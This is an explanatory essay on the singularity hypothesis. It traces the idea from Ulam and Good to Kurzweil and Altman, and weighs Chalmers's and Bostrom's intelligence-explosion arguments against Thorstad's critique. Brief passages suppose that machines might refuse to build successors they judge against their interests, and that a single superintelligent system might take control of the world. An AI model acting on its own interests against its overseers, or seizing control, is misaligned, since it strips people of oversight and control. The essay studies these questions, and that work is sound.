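# The singularity hypothesis, its critics, and the comparison with climate change denial

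## What the singularity hypothesis claims and what a critic can reject

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that machines able to improve themselves will quickly become vastly more intelligent than humans, causing a break in human history. Its advocates usually propose that this would happen through an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a better one faster than the last. The process would end in superintelligence, an intelligence far above the best humans in nearly every field. Advocates think a singularity is likely, though some welcome it and others fear it. Critics think it is unlikely, incoherent or unsupported.

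Critics of the singularity hypothesis have dismissed its advocates as religious or self-interested, and some advocates have dismissed critics as deniers, comparing them to people who deny climate change. Anyone who accuses a critic of denial must identify a particular claim that the critic refuses to accept. This is difficult because writers have used the word "singularity" for several different things since the 1950s.

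### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through *John von Neumann*, an obituary of the computing pioneer by his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. His account does not mention intelligent machines. Later writers credit the remark to von Neumann, but Ulam summarized the conversation without recording who had put it that way.

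In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a still better one. Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He wanted it built soon because he thought human survival depended on it. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but no one did.

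Vernor Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, combined von Neumann's term with Good's mechanism. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways it might arise: computers that become "awake", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. His argument for a break rested on an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, whereas humans can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought that minds running such trials at far higher speeds would leave humans behind as humans had left the animals. At that point "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge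 noted that von Neumann had apparently been thinking of ordinary technical progress. Vinge himself considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, and thought that without it the world would merely get a glut of technical riches.

*The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), defines the singularity more broadly, as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life. Kurzweil extrapolated this from exponential trends in technology. Whereas Good expected machines to leave humanity behind, Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines until no distinction remained between the two. He granted that the growth rates would stay finite and would only "appear to rupture the fabric of human history", at least to people who had not enhanced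 themselves.

### Eden's three components

These accounts disagree so much about cause, duration and even whose intelligence will grow that it is reasonable to ask whether they share one hypothesis. Amnon Eden (2016) answered in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers from the London think tank Sapience Project, that every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century has the same three components.

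- **Superintelligence.** Minds appear that are so far beyond human ones that measures such as IQ lose their meaning.
- **Acceleration.** Some quantity grows at an increasing pace. Authors differ on which: Good had intelligence in mind, Kurzweil the computation that a fixed sum of money buys, others economic growth.
- **Discontinuity.** History reaches a turning point, which might take a few hours or some decades. Eden traced the image to black holes rather than to mathematics: an outside observer cannot see past a black hole's event horizon, and nothing that crosses it comes back.

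The scheme fits Vinge best. Von Neumann's remark includes acceleration and discontinuity but not superintelligence, and Kurzweil's discontinuity depends on the observer. The three parts are still useful because a critic can accept some and reject the rest. Eden's example is the physicist Eric Chaisson, who tracks the evolution of galaxies, living things and machines by a single physical quantity, the rate at which energy flows through a given mass. Chaisson accepts acceleration, and he accepts superintelligence as the next evolutionary leap. He rejects discontinuity because, on a cosmic scale, he sees no reason to rank this step above earlier arrivals of complex systems.

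Eden also distinguished two kinds of singularity. In the first, artificial intelligence becomes superhuman, which writers often treat as a mortal danger. In the second, technology amplifies human intelligence until our descendants are superhuman, which writers usually treat as an escape from disease and ageing. An argument that machines cannot think does not rule out the second kind, which Vinge in 1993 considered the easier route to superhuman intelligence. Eden blamed much of the confusion in the press on journalists who mixed up the two. The dispute about deniers is almost entirely about the first kind.

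### How the word loosened

In June 2025 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Fortune (2025) reported a heated argument about the claim on social media. Altman never defined "singularity" in the essay. His account fully includes Eden's acceleration, since he imagined AI helping researchers do a decade's work in a year or even a month. He also thought superintelligence was close. But his account mostly leaves out the discontinuity. He wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit", that progress follows "one smooth curve", and that living through it will probably feel manageable. He did expect the 2030s to differ wildly from any earlier time, but he also expected people to go on loving their families and swimming in lakes.

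The meaning of "event horizon" has also changed. For Eden it marked the limit of what anyone can foresee. Altman declared it crossed, then forecast AI systems with novel insights for 2026 and capable robots for 2027. He was more careful about self-improvement than his opening line suggested. He conceded that people using AI tools to build better AI differs from an AI rewriting its own code unaided, and called the former a "larval version" of the process. Altman was not the first to loosen the hypothesis, since Kurzweil had already described a singularity without infinite growth.

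In 2026 the payments company Stripe told its investors that the singularity had begun on 1 January, according to *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1* (The Free Press Journal). Its executives admitted that the term was vague and perhaps overused, and their evidence included a sharp rise in the rate at which people were founding firms. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, used the term in a sense closer to Good's. "The singularity is here," he said in a lecture in Bangkok, according to *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (Asianet Newsable, 2026). He meant that AI had started to contribute to research, including research that leads to better AI. Someone can accept that this feedback loop has begun and still doubt that it will lead to superintelligence.

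In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the term. (Elon Musk had made the same announcement in January.) Marcus then tried several definitions: technology growing beyond human control, humans merging with AI, a future nobody can predict, and Good's machine that surpasses everyone. He judged that the world of 2026 met none of them. Marcus was denying that the singularity has arrived, which leaves open whether one is coming.

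### Five claims in one dispute

Some advocates have long kept the parts of their case separate. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, reviewed the evidence for three claims: that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI would then have a good chance of following, and that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit them enormously. Human-level AI here means AI that can do about what a capable human can across most intellectual work. The present dispute needs a finer division, because it also involves the AI that already exists, and because whether human-level AI is possible is a separate question from when it will come. That makes five claims:

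1. Present AI is highly capable.
2. Human-level AI is possible.
3. Human-level AI is near.
4. Human-level AI would lead quickly to superintelligence.
5. Superintelligence would be dangerous.

The five claims are not fully independent, because anyone who thinks human-level AI is impossible must also deny that it is near. Apart from that, each can be rejected on its own. The last two are about what would happen if such machines existed, so a person can accept them without expecting the machines to exist.

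**Present AI is highly capable.** Vinge did not believe this of the AI of 1993, though he held the other four claims. He expected critics of machine intelligence to get favorable press for some time, and imagined the breakthrough surprising researchers because all their earlier models had been "catatonic". Someone today could similarly think chatbots are weak but expect a different method to succeed within a few years.

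**Human-level AI is possible.** Vinge wrote that the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had made widely respected arguments against "machine sapience", and granted that there might never be a singularity if either was right. Someone persuaded by Penrose can still admire what present systems do and agree that a superintelligence would be dangerous if one were built. However, "sapience" suggests understanding or awareness, while the definition of human-level AI above concerns only the work a machine can do. An argument against machine awareness therefore bears on this claim only if the work requires awareness.

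**Human-level AI is near.** Vinge also described an August 1992 workshop on thinking machines, whose participants generally agreed that minds can exist outside biology. Most thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, in which case the computers of the day could have been too weak by a factor of ten billion. Closing that gap would take about 33 doublings, or 66 years at one doubling every two years, though Vinge feared that hardware progress would stall first. A member of that minority could accept the rest of the hypothesis and just expect a long wait. Proponents also differ on how near human-level AI is. Vinge's range ends in 2030, while Muehlhauser and Salamon allowed until 2100.

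**Human-level AI would lead quickly to superintelligence.** Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. He used the question to distinguish "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind that merely thinks fast, from a "strong" kind that differs in quality, but a critic can use it to doubt that the first would quickly lead to the second. Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2030 and runs a thousand times faster than a person. The critic may think that it would still be a human-level mind, and that the step up in quality would take many decades of further work. This critic rejects the intelligence explosion but accepts that human-level AI could arrive, even soon, and that superintelligence would be dangerous.

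**Superintelligence would be dangerous.** Altman comes close to rejecting only this claim. He said on a podcast in July 2026, "We're now, like, in the singularity," and expected it to be "hugely positive", as ABC News reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). But he also spoke of "very real safety issues", according to The Indian Express in *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*. A clearer example would be someone who expects superintelligence within years and does not worry about it. Doubt about the danger is called AI risk scepticism, and it differs from doubt that a singularity will occur. Clark also announced the singularity, but in the same lecture he warned of biological and cyber weapons and of systems too fast for people to supervise.

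Strictly, the singularity hypothesis requires only two of the five claims, that human-level AI is possible and that superintelligence would quickly follow, plus the break in history that Chaisson rejects. A person can think that today's AI is overrated, that human-level machines are a century off, or that a superintelligence would be harmless, without rejecting the hypothesis. In practice, advocates attach dates and dangers to it, so opponents often attack those, and both sides think they are arguing about the whole hypothesis.

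A sceptic about any of these claims withholds belief or rejects the claim because the evidence seems too weak, but stays open to better evidence. A denialist rejects a well-established finding, using methods that would let them dismiss any evidence. Calling a critic a denialist therefore implies both that the claim is well established and that the critic handles evidence in this way.

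## The case that an intelligence explosion will occur

Good argued for an intelligence explosion in a few sentences, and later advocates have tried to work out what else it would require and how fast it would go. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) broke Good's reasoning into premises so that opponents could see which one they would have to deny. He thought the case was good enough that people should take the hypothesis very seriously, though he did not claim to have a proof.

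### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" was his term for superintelligence, which he placed at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. His argument goes:

1. Barring defeaters, people will create AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, barring defeaters.
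3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, barring defeaters.
4. So, barring defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long.

By "before long" he meant within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades. Many advocates expected much faster progress, but he wanted a conclusion that was conservative and still interesting. In 2010 he thought he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he gave it a better than even chance of arriving before 2100.

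A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a ban on the research could do this. Chalmers did not count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because the argument would then reach only the almost trivial conclusion that there will be superintelligence unless something prevents it. If machines turn out to be incapable of designing better machines, for example, that would make the argument wrong rather than count as a defeater.

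Chalmers gave two reasons to believe the first premise. One is that the brain appears to be a machine, meaning a system of parts that obey physical laws. People should eventually be able to simulate such a machine closely enough to reproduce its behavior, and a simulation that behaved like a human would count as AI. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster.

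Chalmers then answered objections that Penrose and Searle could raise. Penrose thinks the brain depends on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replied that if these processes are physical, as Penrose believes, engineers could build a device that uses them, since the argument doesn't require AI to be an ordinary computer. Searle argued that a perfect simulation of a brain might not understand anything. Chalmers set this aside by measuring intelligence entirely by behavior, because a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood them.

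The remaining objection is that something nonphysical helps run the brain and that nobody can reproduce it. Chalmers thought the evidence was against this view but did not consider the matter settled. He also admitted that the history of AI was discouraging, because researchers had repeatedly announced promising methods that later disappointed them.

The second premise depends on how people reach human-level AI. Chalmers called a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. He pointed out that ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, because copying a brain more accurately does not make the copy more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is, since researchers who reach human level with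 a learning algorithm can usually improve the algorithm or train the system for longer. Chalmers thought that even a non-extendible method would help researchers find an extendible one. Someone who rejects this premise has to believe that human intelligence happens to lie at or near a limit, either on how intelligent anything can be or on what humans can create.

### The proportionality thesis

The third premise draws on Good's idea. If people create a machine that is 10% more intelligent than they are and 10% better at designing intelligent machines, it can create a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and that successor can do the same. This assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, 49 steps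 of 10% would reach it.

Without the thesis, the process can fizzle out even though every machine is better than the last. Chalmers imagined a 10% gain that leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on, which levels off at about 21% above the starting point. He called the thesis the most crucial assumption in the argument and considered it the most promising target for opponents.

In its defence, he argued that the returns might well be more than proportionate, because a 10% increase in the relevant abilities would probably lead to many kinds of breakthroughs. He gave the example of the computing pioneer Alan Turing. He suggested that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing designs a computer while the average person designs nothing important. Critics have replied that one early case in computing cannot show what happens after dozens of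 generations.

Chalmers needed the thesis to hold only for one type of machine that people can build, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. Whether intelligence explodes also depends on how one measures it, because a quantity that grows explosively on one scale may grow slowly on a logarithmic version of that scale. He therefore restricted the argument to measures that roughly match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

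Some critics doubt that intelligence is a single thing. Chalmers answered them with a version of the argument that doesn't require it to be. It starts with an ability that helps a system create successors with more of that same ability, such as programming. If people can create a better programmer than themselves, and it can create a better one in turn, programming ability will explode. Any other ability that rises along with programming will explode too, so much depends on how abilities are connected. Better programmers would plausibly build systems that are better at science, but it is less obvious that they would build wiser ones.

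### What might stop it

Chalmers summed up his analysis as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity". An opponent can therefore claim that no ability amplifies itself for long, that the abilities which do are not connected to anything people care about, or that defeaters will prevent people or machines from using the abilities they have.

Chalmers thought defeaters were the most serious obstacle to an intelligence explosion, and that motives were more likely to prevent one than disasters or shortages. He acknowledged that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources, but he expected enough energy for many generations of machines. But people might decide not to build AI+, or governments might forbid it. The machines might also refuse to create successors, either because people had designed them to refuse or because they saw that a successor would not be in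 their interests.

Rivalry makes a ban on AI+ less likely. Chalmers discussed the question with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, who generally agreed that the US military would not try to prevent AI+, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first. An advocate could also argue that an intelligence explosion needs just one AI+ that strongly values creating a more intelligent one. Chalmers accepted that this would probably work if that machine came first, but thought that if others already existed, they might be able to stop it.

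### Why it might be fast

An argument that each machine will design a better one does not establish how long each step takes. Chalmers supported the "soon after" in his argument by adding that machines beyond human level would run on much faster hardware than the brain. Faster hardware can also create its own feedback loop, which he called a speed explosion and traced to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff.

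Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, summarized the idea in a 1996 article. Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of work by their designers. Once the designers are computers that think at human speed, the first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so they complete the next two years' worth of work in one year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and the infinite series adds up to four years. Yudkowsky later marked the article as obsolete and stopped endorsing his estimate.

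A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other, but Chalmers thought the two would work particularly well together. If every doubling of speed also came with a 10% gain in intelligence, both would pass any finite level within four years. He added that the laws of physics would eventually stop this growth, but saw no reason to think that human thought was anywhere near the limits.

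### Bostrom's speed formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made speed central to his version of the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He proposed that

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Thorstad (2024) explains optimisation power and recalcitrance in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which criticizes the argument for an intelligence explosion. Optimisation power is the amount of design effort going into an AI system, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Intelligence therefore grows quickly when optimisation power is high and recalcitrance is low.

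Optimisation power should rise once a machine can help with its own design. If a machine that is twice as intelligent contributes twice as much effort, and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows in proportion to its current level, which is exponential growth. Exponential growth need not be fast. Thorstad points out that something growing at 2% a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold.

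Bostrom got much faster growth by supposing that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He based this on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Adding improvements in software, he imagined a system whose capability doubles every 18 months while people put in roughly constant effort. Each doubling adds twice as many units of capability as the one before, so each unit takes half as much effort. Recalcitrance is then inversely proportional to intelligence.

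Suppose the machine also contributes effort, in proportion to its intelligence. Doubling the intelligence then doubles the effort and halves the recalcitrance, so intelligence grows four times as fast. This is hyperbolic growth, which, unlike exponential growth, reaches infinity in a finite time. In Bostrom's example, according to Thorstad, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold shortly before the end of month 18, and approaches infinity at 18 months. These figures follow if the machine at first contributes as much as all the people working on it, and those people keep up the same effort.

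Bostrom also gave reasons to expect low recalcitrance around human level. If the first human-level AI is an emulated brain, its makers could quickly find ways to simplify it and make it run faster. Developers could give a system more knowledge by letting it read something like the entire Library of Congress, or run it on more and better hardware. Only one software insight may be missing. Bostrom, following Yudkowsky, suggested that the difference between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the difference between Einstein and a superintelligence. If so, there is no reason for progress to stall when machines reach human level.

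Bostrom called the rise from human-level intelligence to superintelligence a takeoff. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of his chapter on the subject. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was highly likely. Much of his confidence depends on falling recalcitrance, and critics dispute his reading of the history behind it, since the effort that went into chips was far from constant.

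### Kurzweil's extrapolation

Bostrom used the trend in computing as evidence about one term in a formula, whereas Kurzweil based his whole case on trends. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that every evolutionary process speeds up because each stage provides better tools for the next. He counted technology as a continuation of biological evolution, which took billions of years to produce the first cells and a few hundred thousand to produce *Homo sapiens*. He also argued that people invest more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the rate of exponential growth itself increases.

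Kurzweil knew that no particular technology improves forever. Each follows an S-shaped curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then leveling off. He argued that a new technology takes over when the old one nears its limit, so the overall trend continues. He predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits would probably come next.

His best evidence was a chart of 49 calculating machines and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how much computing speed $1,000 could buy. Speed for a given price kept rising through five successive technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and the growth accelerated. Speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote.

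He offered a simple mathematical model to explain the chart. In it, computing power is proportional to people's knowledge of how to build computers, and computers help people gain that knowledge at a rate proportional to their power. Computing power therefore grows exponentially. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, the growth rate keeps rising.

Kurzweil then extended the curve. He estimated that the brain has 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections, and that each connection performs 200 calculations a second, for a total of 20 million billion calculations a second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2023, and the computing power of all human brains combined by about 2049. If his estimate of the brain's capacity were too low by a factor of 100, these dates would be only about six years later, because the growth is so fast.

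Kurzweil acknowledged that computing power alone does not make a machine intelligent. He expected people to develop the software by scanning the brain and copying its principles of operation, and he thought scanning was also improving exponentially. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicted good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and computers that could pass for human in conversation by the end of that decade. He expected the singularity around 2045, according to *Progress at light speed* in The Christian Science Monitor.

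Kurzweil predicts self-improving machines by extrapolating the trend. He answered the objection that progress would become too fast for humans to keep up by saying that machines would take over and continue it. For Good and Chalmers, by contrast, machines that design better machines cause the explosion, which could start after decades of slow progress. Evidence that Kurzweil's curves are flattening would therefore not refute Good's argument. Chalmers did not think hardware trends were a good guide to when human-level AI would arrive, because he considered software the main bottleneck.

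### A growth model for AI software

More recent advocates have focused on the possibility of an explosion in software alone. In a rough research note, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguished three feedback loops: AI could write better AI software, help to design better chips, or help to produce more chips. The software loop does not require new factories, so it could be the fastest.

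Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, considered AI systems that can do all of AI research themselves, from choosing a question to testing the finished system. Such systems would improve their own software, and the improved systems would do more research. But research also tends to get harder as people make the easier discoveries. Eth and Davidson concluded from evidence on past research that this feedback loop could overcome the diminishing returns.

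The outcome of the contest depends on one number, the returns parameter r. It is the number of times AI software doubles in capability each time the total research effort put into it doubles. If r is 2, doubling the total effort doubles capability twice, making the software four times as capable. If r is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles capability.

A simple growth model shows why r matters so much. Suppose the hardware is fixed and AI systems do all the research, so that the amount of research per month is proportional to the capability of the software. For example, software that is twice as efficient could run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Each doubling of capability requires the total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling also costs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But the systems now work twice as fast. Dividing the extra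 cost by the extra speed gives the time that each doubling takes compared with the previous one:

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

At r = 2, each doubling requires about 1.41 times as much effort as the last, but the systems work twice as fast, so it takes only 0.71 times as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes about 8.5 months, then 6, then 4.2, and the infinite series adds up to about 41 months. At r = 1, each doubling requires twice as much effort and the systems work twice as fast, so the pace stays the same. At r = 0.8, the required effort rises faster than the speed, and each doubling takes about 19% longer than the last.

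| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 months | 16 days | about 40 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 14.3 months | 57 months | nearly 25 years |

In every row, ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as capable. Whether this takes a little over three years or a quarter of a century depends entirely on r, which researchers have tried to measure.

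In Bostrom's example, constant effort doubles a system every 18 months, so each doubling takes the same amount of effort. In the growth model, progress accelerates even if each doubling takes more effort than the last, as long as the effort required less than doubles each time. An advocate can therefore accept that good ideas get harder to find and still expect an explosion.

Capability becomes infinite after 41 months only in the equation. By the twentieth doubling at r = 2, the systems would have to double their capability in about half a day. Physical limits would end the process first, since a fixed set of chips can do only so much computation, however good the software is. Davidson and Houlden's more detailed model, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, includes the distance to such limits and allows for the fact that doubling the number of researchers working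 at the same time may not double progress.

Practical delays could slow progress earlier. Training a new AI system from scratch takes months, and testing new ideas often requires a lot of computation, which is a serious constraint if the hardware is fixed. Eth and Davidson replied that better algorithms had made both training and experiments more efficient in the past. If that continued, the delays would shrink.

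Even an explosion that stopped after ten doublings could be enough for the advocates, unless it only let the same chips run a thousand times as many human-level researchers. Those researchers would still have to discover how to build something more intelligent than themselves, the step Chalmers defended with his second and third premises.

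## The case that it will not occur

Many critics of the singularity hypothesis accept that human-level AI is possible but doubt what advocates expect to happen next. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. In a paper published online in 2024 and in print in 2025, he gives five reasons to doubt that their intelligence could then grow as fast and for as long as the hypothesis requires, and argues that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has overcome them.

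He claims only that advocates have not given enough evidence for an intelligence explosion, not that one is physically impossible. In one sentence he goes further and writes that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". His five reasons cannot support that, because a lack of evidence for a claim justifies doubting it but does not show that it is false.

### The burden of proof

The hypothesis requires enormous growth in machine intelligence. In Chalmers's version, machines end up as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim, meaning one that is improbable before considering the specific evidence. Advocates therefore need strong evidence, and it is not enough to show that such growth is possible or that a few facts support it.

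He uses world population to show how extrapolation can fail. Population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026 if the trend continued. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projection he cites shows population levelling off at about 11 billion by 2100.

Some advocates reply that explosive growth is not extraordinary, because it has happened before. One reader argued this in the comments on *Summary*, a digest of the paper on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. The reader cited research by David Roodman suggesting that the world economy has grown hyperbolically over the long run, but conceded that this would not by itself imply a singularity in intelligence. The population example also weakens the reply, because that curve fitted past growth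 and then stopped fitting.

Other advocates defend a more modest claim. In *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to the recent philosophical criticism, Tom Davidson and a co-author distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version has much better support and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could still quickly change what AI can do in ways that matter for safety. The philosopher Toby Ord also allows that self-improvement might produce important but non-explosive growth.

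Thorstad thinks the slower scenarios are less dangerous. If AI improves more slowly, rival projects have more time to compete and people more time to react, so it is harder to argue that a single system would take control of the world. The two sides disagree about the danger of a slow takeoff as well as the probability of a fast one.

A commenter on Riley Harris's summary of the paper asked what evidence would convince Thorstad, short of an intelligence explosion starting. The answer matters for the charge of denialism, because a denialist would dismiss any evidence. Thorstad describes evidence he would take seriously. He invites advocates to find a measure of performance that plausibly tracks intelligence and shows consistent exponential growth, and to explain why growth on that measure would make machines proportionally better at designing AI. This is a demanding standard, but evidence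 could meet it.

### Ideas that become harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. People make the easy discoveries first, and each later one takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014, but the research effort needed to double hardware capacity rose eighteenfold.

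He argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems rather than the people working on them. He grants that machines have the advantage of being good at storing large amounts of knowledge, whereas human researchers have trouble mastering everything their predecessors discovered.

Advocates mostly accept that ideas get harder to find, and their growth model allows for it. In the discussion under Harris's summary, a defender of the paper replied that Thorstad treats diminishing returns as one reason for doubt, which advocates need a strong argument to overcome, and never called them a decisive obstacle.

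His chip example fits the growth model well. Hardware doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, at one doubling every two years. If the effort per doubling rose eighteenfold in that time, each doubling took about 15% more effort than the one before, which corresponds to a returns parameter of about 5. Returns can therefore diminish for decades and still be far above the threshold of 1.

However, this calculation measures growth in transistors rather than in intelligence, which is what the hypothesis is about. The difference also matters for Thorstad's reply to Bostrom. Bostrom had assumed that roughly constant effort keeps doubling a system's capability, so that recalcitrance, the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence, falls. Thorstad answers that the effort was far from constant and that recalcitrance has been rising. But the effort per doubling can rise while the effort per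 unit falls. If the units are transistors, the last of the 21 doublings added about a million times as many units as the first for about eighteen times the effort, so recalcitrance fell by a factor of tens of thousands. It rose only if every doubling of hardware adds roughly the same amount of intelligence, which is close to what Thorstad believes.

The question cannot be settled without a unit of intelligence. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, points out that he gave no units for intelligence, optimisation power or recalcitrance, though it still finds his model useful for making intuitions explicit.

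Thorstad considers some of Bostrom's other suggestions plausible but not strong enough to support the hypothesis. Engineers could probably improve the first emulated brain quickly, but Bostrom conceded that the improvements might soon bring diminishing returns. A machine could read the whole Library of Congress, but humanity already has those books and is not superintelligent. Bostrom also suggests that a single software insight may be all that is missing, but Thorstad thinks this merely restates the hope behind the hypothesis.

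Recent AI progress does not refute the argument that ideas get harder to find. Companies have greatly increased their spending on AI, so fast progress could come from good returns or simply from much more effort. To tell these apart, one has to compare the progress with the resources that went into it.

### Bottlenecks and limits

One slow step can hold up a whole process. If only nine-tenths of an algorithm can be sped up, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times faster. Thorstad takes this example from the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues. By the same arithmetic, AI could make research a thousand times faster only if all but 0.1% of the original work sped up. He doubts that anyone could speed up mining, factory construction and power generation that much overnight. He also suggests that some software has little room left to improve, because computer scientists have worked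 on problems such as search for a very long time.

Two commenters under the summary by Harris objected. One argued that researchers can often substitute one resource for another. If they run short of data, for example, they can design algorithms that learn from less of it or use more computing power to generate it. The other argued that the reasoning about bottlenecks would also have ruled out AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go and became far better than any human. But AlphaZero only shows that machines can become superhuman at a particular task. It did not do the research that produced it, so it is weak evidence of how fast an entire research process can go.

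Substitution also has limits, because some work has to happen in sequence and adding researchers does not speed it up. Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report for the research organisation Epoch AI that this constraint could delay a singularity even after AI has automated research and development. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites his report among recent work on the question.

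Physical limits are a more permanent obstacle. According to Thorstad, the transistors in the best chips are about ten times as wide as an atom, chips can overheat if too much energy goes through them, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. He expects any route to better AI to run into limits like these eventually. Engineers may find ways around some of them, but growth will probably slow while they look.

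In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh adds that any machine must obey physical laws such as the speed of light. He sees no reason to think that human intelligence is near the limit, but little reason to think that the limit is far above it. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), Roman Yampolskiy replies that the limits may be so far away that people would still see an intelligence explosion. Nobody has measured how far away the limits are, and recent AI progress has not settled the question.

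Walsh also appeals to problems that more computing power cannot solve. Some are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer every case correctly. Others become harder so quickly as they grow that even exponential improvements in computers cannot keep up. Yampolskiy answers that a superintelligence does not have to solve every problem. This is a good reply because the hypothesis compares machines with people, who cannot solve undecidable problems either.

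### How much intelligence more resources buy

Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reserves. He adds that the number of transistors in the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which he finds hard to believe. If intelligence grows more slowly than hardware, even exponential growth in intelligence would require hardware to grow faster than exponentially.

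But whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. On the usual Elo scale, which is used to rate chess and Go programs, a gain of 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points every decade therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in odds. Chalmers makes this general point about logarithmic scales, as does Walsh, himself a critic. The chess results are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, although they show that each gain in rating takes much more computing power.

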